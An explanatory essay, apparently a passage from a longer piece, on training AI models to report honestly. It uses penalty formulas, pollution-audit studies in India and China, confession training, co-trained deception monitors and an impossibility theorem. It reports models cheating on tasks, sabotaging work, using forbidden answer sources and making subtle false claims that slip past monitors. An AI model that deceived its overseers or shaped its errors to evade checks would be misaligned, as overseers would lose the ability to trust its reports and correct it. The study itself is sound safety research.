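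On this view, an AI's task does not inherently take priority over its honesty. Suppose an AI has a fixed amount of effort to divide between success at its task, A, and honesty, B, and values the result as log A + log B. It does best by dividing the effort equally and worst by giving either one nothing. So two aims can compete for an AI's effort without the AI wanting to get rid of either.

Defenders of Soares's argument doubt that developers know how to instil such an aim. Developers can penalise only the deception they detect, so training for honesty may be indistinguishable from training to avoid getting caught. Honesty may also be harder to define than a task such as designing a protein, because it rules out so many kinds of behaviour, and a small misunderstanding about borderline cases could do great harm. Others reply that honesty may be a fairly simple idea, and that people learn it,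 though imperfectly, without seeing every possible lie.

Some researchers want to train AI to report faithfully on its own internal workings, which goes further than penalising deceptive behaviour. Soares expects similar trouble with this approach, because an AI could understand its own workings and still not care about reporting them.

Soares's argument rests on a story instead of an experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how likely deep deceptiveness is. The closest evidence is probably Anthropic's experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage other work. Nobody had rewarded the sabotage, which supports Soares. But training had rewarded the cheating, and his story doesn't depend on cheating being rewarded first.

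Checking reports is one way to attempt Soares's other solution, which is to change the fact that deception is useful. If false reports lose more reward than they gain, an AI that looks for advantages won't find one in false reporting, and training won't reinforce it.

### How large a penalty is enough?

In the earlier example, a model that failed at half of its tasks earned 1 for each claim of success that the overseer accepted and nothing for admitting failure. Let m be the share of false claims that the overseer misses, and k the penalty for each one it catches. A false claim then earns, on average,

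m − (1 − m)k

This is less than the zero that an admission earns if

k > m / (1 − m)

When the overseer misses 30% of false claims, the penalty must be above about 0.43 for honesty to earn more than always claiming success. With a penalty of 1, always claiming success earns 0.30 per task, compared with 0.50 for honesty. Under the replicator equation, the share of failures that the model reports as successes then falls from 95% to 5% in about 29 units of time.

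| Share of false claims the overseer misses | Penalty needed for each one it catches |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The required penalty rises steeply as the overseer misses a larger share of false claims, because the penalty for each one it catches has to cancel the gains from all those it misses. If it misses 90%, nine get through for every one it catches.

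Heavy penalties can also deter true claims if the overseer sometimes rejects them. Suppose it wrongly rejects and penalises a share f of true claims. A true claim then earns (1 − f) − fk on average, so it isn't worth making once the penalty k is above (1 − f)/f. If f is 10%, that limit is 9. An overseer that also misses 90% of false claims therefore can't deter lies without deterring truthful reports of success. If m is the share of false claims it misses, a suitable penalty exists only when m + f is less than 1, so the overseer must accept true claims more often than false ones.

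The overseer could instead reward admissions of failure. If an admission earns slightly more than 0.3, a false claim earns less on average when m = 0.3, even without a penalty. But failure then earns almost a third as much as success, so the model has less to gain from doing the task well.

The same approach applies to guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests state such a confidence target in their instructions. A model then scores best by answering when its chance of being right is above the target and saying "I don't know" otherwise.

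Training a model to follow changing confidence targets may be harder than scoring it by them. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), several existing methods reward right answers, penalise errors and let the model abstain, but they build in one fixed attitude to risk. An earlier method put the target in the prompt but failed to teach the model to behave differently at different targets. The paper proposes a new method for teaching this.

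### Why checks favour the errors they miss

The formula treats all false claims as equally easy to miss. Suppose instead that the overseer misses 10% of obvious false claims and 80% of subtle ones, and that the penalty is 1. At first the model makes obvious false claims after 40% of its failures and subtle ones after 2%.

The overseer then misses only 13% of all false claims. The formula gives a required penalty of 0.15, so a penalty of 1 looks more than sufficient. But an obvious false claim loses 0.8 on average while a subtle one gains 0.6, because subtle ones would need a penalty above 4. Training removes the obvious claims and strengthens the subtle ones:

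| Share of failed tasks | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious false claim | 40% | 0% |
| Subtle false claim | 2% | 95% |
| False claim that the overseer catches | 36% | 19% |
| False claim that the overseer misses | 6% | 76% |

A developer who counted only the false claims that the overseer caught would think the problem had nearly halved, when false claims had more than doubled. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless laboratories that were lucky enough to escape penalties spread in much the same way.

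Developers can guard against this by checking a small random sample much more thoroughly and measuring m repeatedly during training. They should keep the results out of the reward, because training would otherwise favour whatever the thorough check misses.

### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of better checking in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could revoke an auditor's licence for false reports, but it did very little to find them. In the formula, k was large and m was close to 1.

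Control plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
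- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again for a random 20% of readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many reported readings fell just below it. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator, made the largest cuts. Like the Chinese mayors before an audit, the plants seem to have changed the true outcome and not only the report.

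Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement didn't come merely from using different auditors. This difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since a firm that misreported out of innocent habit should have done so at every plant.

The old market may also have had a selection effect, because plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Random assignment ended that. But the researchers introduced the changes as one package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each change contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

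The package probably worked better than a 20% chance of a second measurement would have alone. If a false report goes undetected four times out of five, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter it. Fixed pay and random assignment reduced the gain, because auditors no longer had to please the plants to get work. If they cut it to a tenth, a penalty just over 0.4 times the old gain would be enough.

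### Automatic pollution monitors in China

Another way to check reports is to collect the data without relying on the reporter. China began automating its air pollution monitoring stations in 2014, and cities switched on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The weather could not have worsened on the day of the switch in so many places, so a sudden jump in reported pollution points to earlier under-reporting.

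After monitoring was automated, reported levels of PM10, small particles that people can breathe in, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) puts the rise at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average level after automation. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of cities, but clearly distinguishable from zero in only 33 cities. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues add that poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported by more. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so the false figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

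A jump of this kind doesn't show how many officials knew their figures were too low. The government didn't need to find out, because automation would correct honest, habitual under-measuring and deliberate fraud equally well.

A check can produce reports that themselves need checking. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a later reform in which China's central government transferred the stations from local governments to outside firms it chose. Local governments then bought significantly more from the firm assigned to monitor them, which Fisman and colleagues interpret as a way to win over their monitors.

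The party under inspection may also control when the monitor runs. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines an air monitor in Jersey City, USA, that local officials were suspected of deliberately shutting down in 2013. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had forecast bad air. Even if all its readings were accurate, their average would have understated the pollution.

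### Paying for honest admissions

AI developers can also ask a model to report its own faults. In a method Joglekar and colleagues described in 2025, the model answers and then writes a separate confession about its answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't change the reward for the answer.

This reverses the comparison in the running example. In the main answer, admitting failure earns 0 and a false claim earns m on average. Suppose that an honest confession earns 1, and that a false denial also earns 1 if the overseer misses it. Honesty then earns 1 and denial earns m, so honesty does better even if the overseer misses 90% of false denials. (The overseer must also recognise honest confessions. If it wrongly rejects a tenth of them, the advantage disappears at that point.)

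With this method, training can still reward the original false claim, but the developer is more likely to find out about it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can confess only the faults it recognises. Similarly, a hospital manager who sincerely believes that the wait is 12 weeks wouldn't know to admit that the figure is wrong.

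Training a model to admit factual mistakes may also make it more likely to admit deception. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on conversations in which it made factual mistakes and then admitted them when asked. The training covered the mistakes as well as the admissions, which deliberately made the model less accurate on those questions. The researchers then gave it a hidden objective to pursue alongside a user's task while a monitor watched, and questioned it afterwards. The model tended to confess the objective in detail, even under pressure to conceal it. This is encouraging for deception that a model knows about. But the researchers supplied the hidden objective themselves, so the test doesn't cover a habit of flattery that the model has never recognised as flattery.

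### Training the monitor as well

Li and colleagues tried to address subtle errors by letting the check improve along with the model. An agent does a task, and a monitor reads the full record of what the agent did. The monitor either reports a specific deception, citing evidence, or reports that it found none. A verifier, which doesn't change during training, then judges the report. The monitor receives a reward of c for reporting a real deception, 0 for correctly finding none, and −c for reporting a false one or missing a real one. The agent loses reward for each deception that the verifier confirms.

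Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent will be honest and the monitor accurate whenever each does the best it can against the other. The result requires at least one of the truly best policies to be honest. The expected penalty for a deceptive policy must also exceed the extra overestimation it receives compared with that honest policy.

In the earlier software-installation example, the user overestimated the policy of hiding errors by 0.9 and didn't overestimate the policy of showing them, so an expected penalty above 0.9 per run would satisfy the condition. That is more than necessary, because hiding errors would stop looking better than showing them once the expected penalty reached 0.4.

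The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its average score for any possible accusation is within c/2 of the correct score. The correct score for the right response is always at least c higher than for a wrong one, so errors smaller than c/2 can't make the wrong one score higher on average. The penalty has to be somewhat larger to allow for the errors.

For the experiments, Li and colleagues used three small language models that they had first trained to be good at their tasks with no check on deception. In the role-play, the model acted as a professional who had a hidden motive or had made a mistake that only it knew about, and a user then asked questions. The table gives the share of deceptive responses:

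| Model | Rewarded for the task only | Best alternative method | Monitor trained with the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 93.4% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 76.7% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 30.9% | 18.1% | 7.2% |

The paper's summary reports an improvement of 26.0% over the strongest alternatives, which is the average difference in percentage points. Most of it comes from Gemma, where the difference was 54.1 points, compared with 13.0 and 10.9 for the two Qwen models. Another language model judged which responses were deceptive, and it agreed with people on 93.3% of a sample of 480. Its errors could be about as common as the deception that remained, so we shouldn't conclude much from the difference between 6% and 9%.

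Deception under one of the fixed monitors first fell during training and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that the monitor caught simple deception, but once a more elaborate false explanation got past it, training reinforced that explanation until it dominated. We would expect this if checking reports selects for the errors it misses.

The method also worked on tasks with a clearer test of success. In one, the models answered questions by searching for information but could also use a forbidden source of correct answers. After training on task reward alone, all three models used the forbidden source almost every time. With a trained monitor, they almost never did, and they answered between 38% and 47% of the questions correctly without the forbidden source.

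A monitor with only 3 billion parameters kept the 8-billion-parameter agent about as honest as a larger monitor did. This is encouraging for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but the monitor could read the full record, where use of a forbidden tool is easy to see. A weaker monitor would have a harder time catching a false claim that the record doesn't reveal.

The verifier is the weak point in both the theory and the experiments, because the monitor trains against it much as the agent trains against the monitor. In one test, Li and colleagues removed a simple check that evidence quoted by the monitor appeared in the record. The verifier then approved about half of the faulty accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

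The proof also requires the verifier's error to be below c/2 in the worst case. The experiments estimate this error from average error rates, which could be low even if the verifier nearly always gets some kind of deception wrong.

### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that mistakes of this kind prevent honesty under certain assumptions. In the paper's setup, an agent answers questions about things its evaluator can't observe. An answer is honest if it is the one the agent thinks is most likely to be true. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

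The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, given what the agent can see, the answer most likely to be true for some training question differs from the one the evaluator is most likely to approve. According to the theorem, every sufficiently capable agent is then dishonest. Such an agent has an accurate picture of the world, including the evaluator. It gets more reward by giving the answer the evaluator will approve, so it gives that answer while believing another. If head office always accepts 12 weeks as correct, an agent that knows the true wait is 14 weeks will report 12.

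The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, even when conditions change.
- Its answers affect its reward but not the facts it reports on.
- The best answer depends on the state of the world, so the agent has to learn about the world to do well.
- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

Real models don't fully meet the first assumption, so the theorem describes what training pushes them towards, not necessarily where they end up. Under the theorem's definition, an agent is dishonest if it gives even one answer it doesn't believe, so a dishonest agent may still answer truthfully wherever the evaluator judges correctly.

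Friedl and colleagues prove a weaker result for an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every program in the training data as sound or faulty, but would miss subtler faults. A model that reports its own opinion and a model that predicts the engineer's would behave identically in training, so training may produce either. They would differ only on programs whose faults the engineer would miss, which is where developers most need an honest answer.

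The formula for the penalty helps explain why predictable mistakes are so damaging. Suppose one overseer misses 30% of false claims at random, and another always misses three of ten kinds of false claim and catches the rest. Both have m = 0.3 on average, and a penalty of 1 makes lying unprofitable under the first overseer. Under the second, a model that can tell the kinds apart faces m = 1 for the three that are always missed, and no penalty is large enough to make those lies unprofitable because the overseer never imposes it.

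Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction, and say that an evaluator whose mistakes are only random noise may still give the agent a reason to be honest. This is a strong argument for random, unannounced checks like those in Gujarat, where auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a second measurement but not which readings it would cover. Random timing doesn't help if the check has a blind spot, though. Inspecting programs at random won't reveal faults that the engineer can't see.

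The theorem doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' proof, because their proof limits the verifier's errors to ones too small to reverse its judgement. Which result to expect in practice depends on whether real verifiers can meet that limit. Meeting it seems realistic when the record contains clear evidence, but much less so for questions that nobody can check.

For those questions, Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might base feedback on a model's internal workings, since their impossibility result covers only training based on the model's behaviour. Developers would then have to identify what the model believes, which may be hard, since Wen and colleagues' probe failed.
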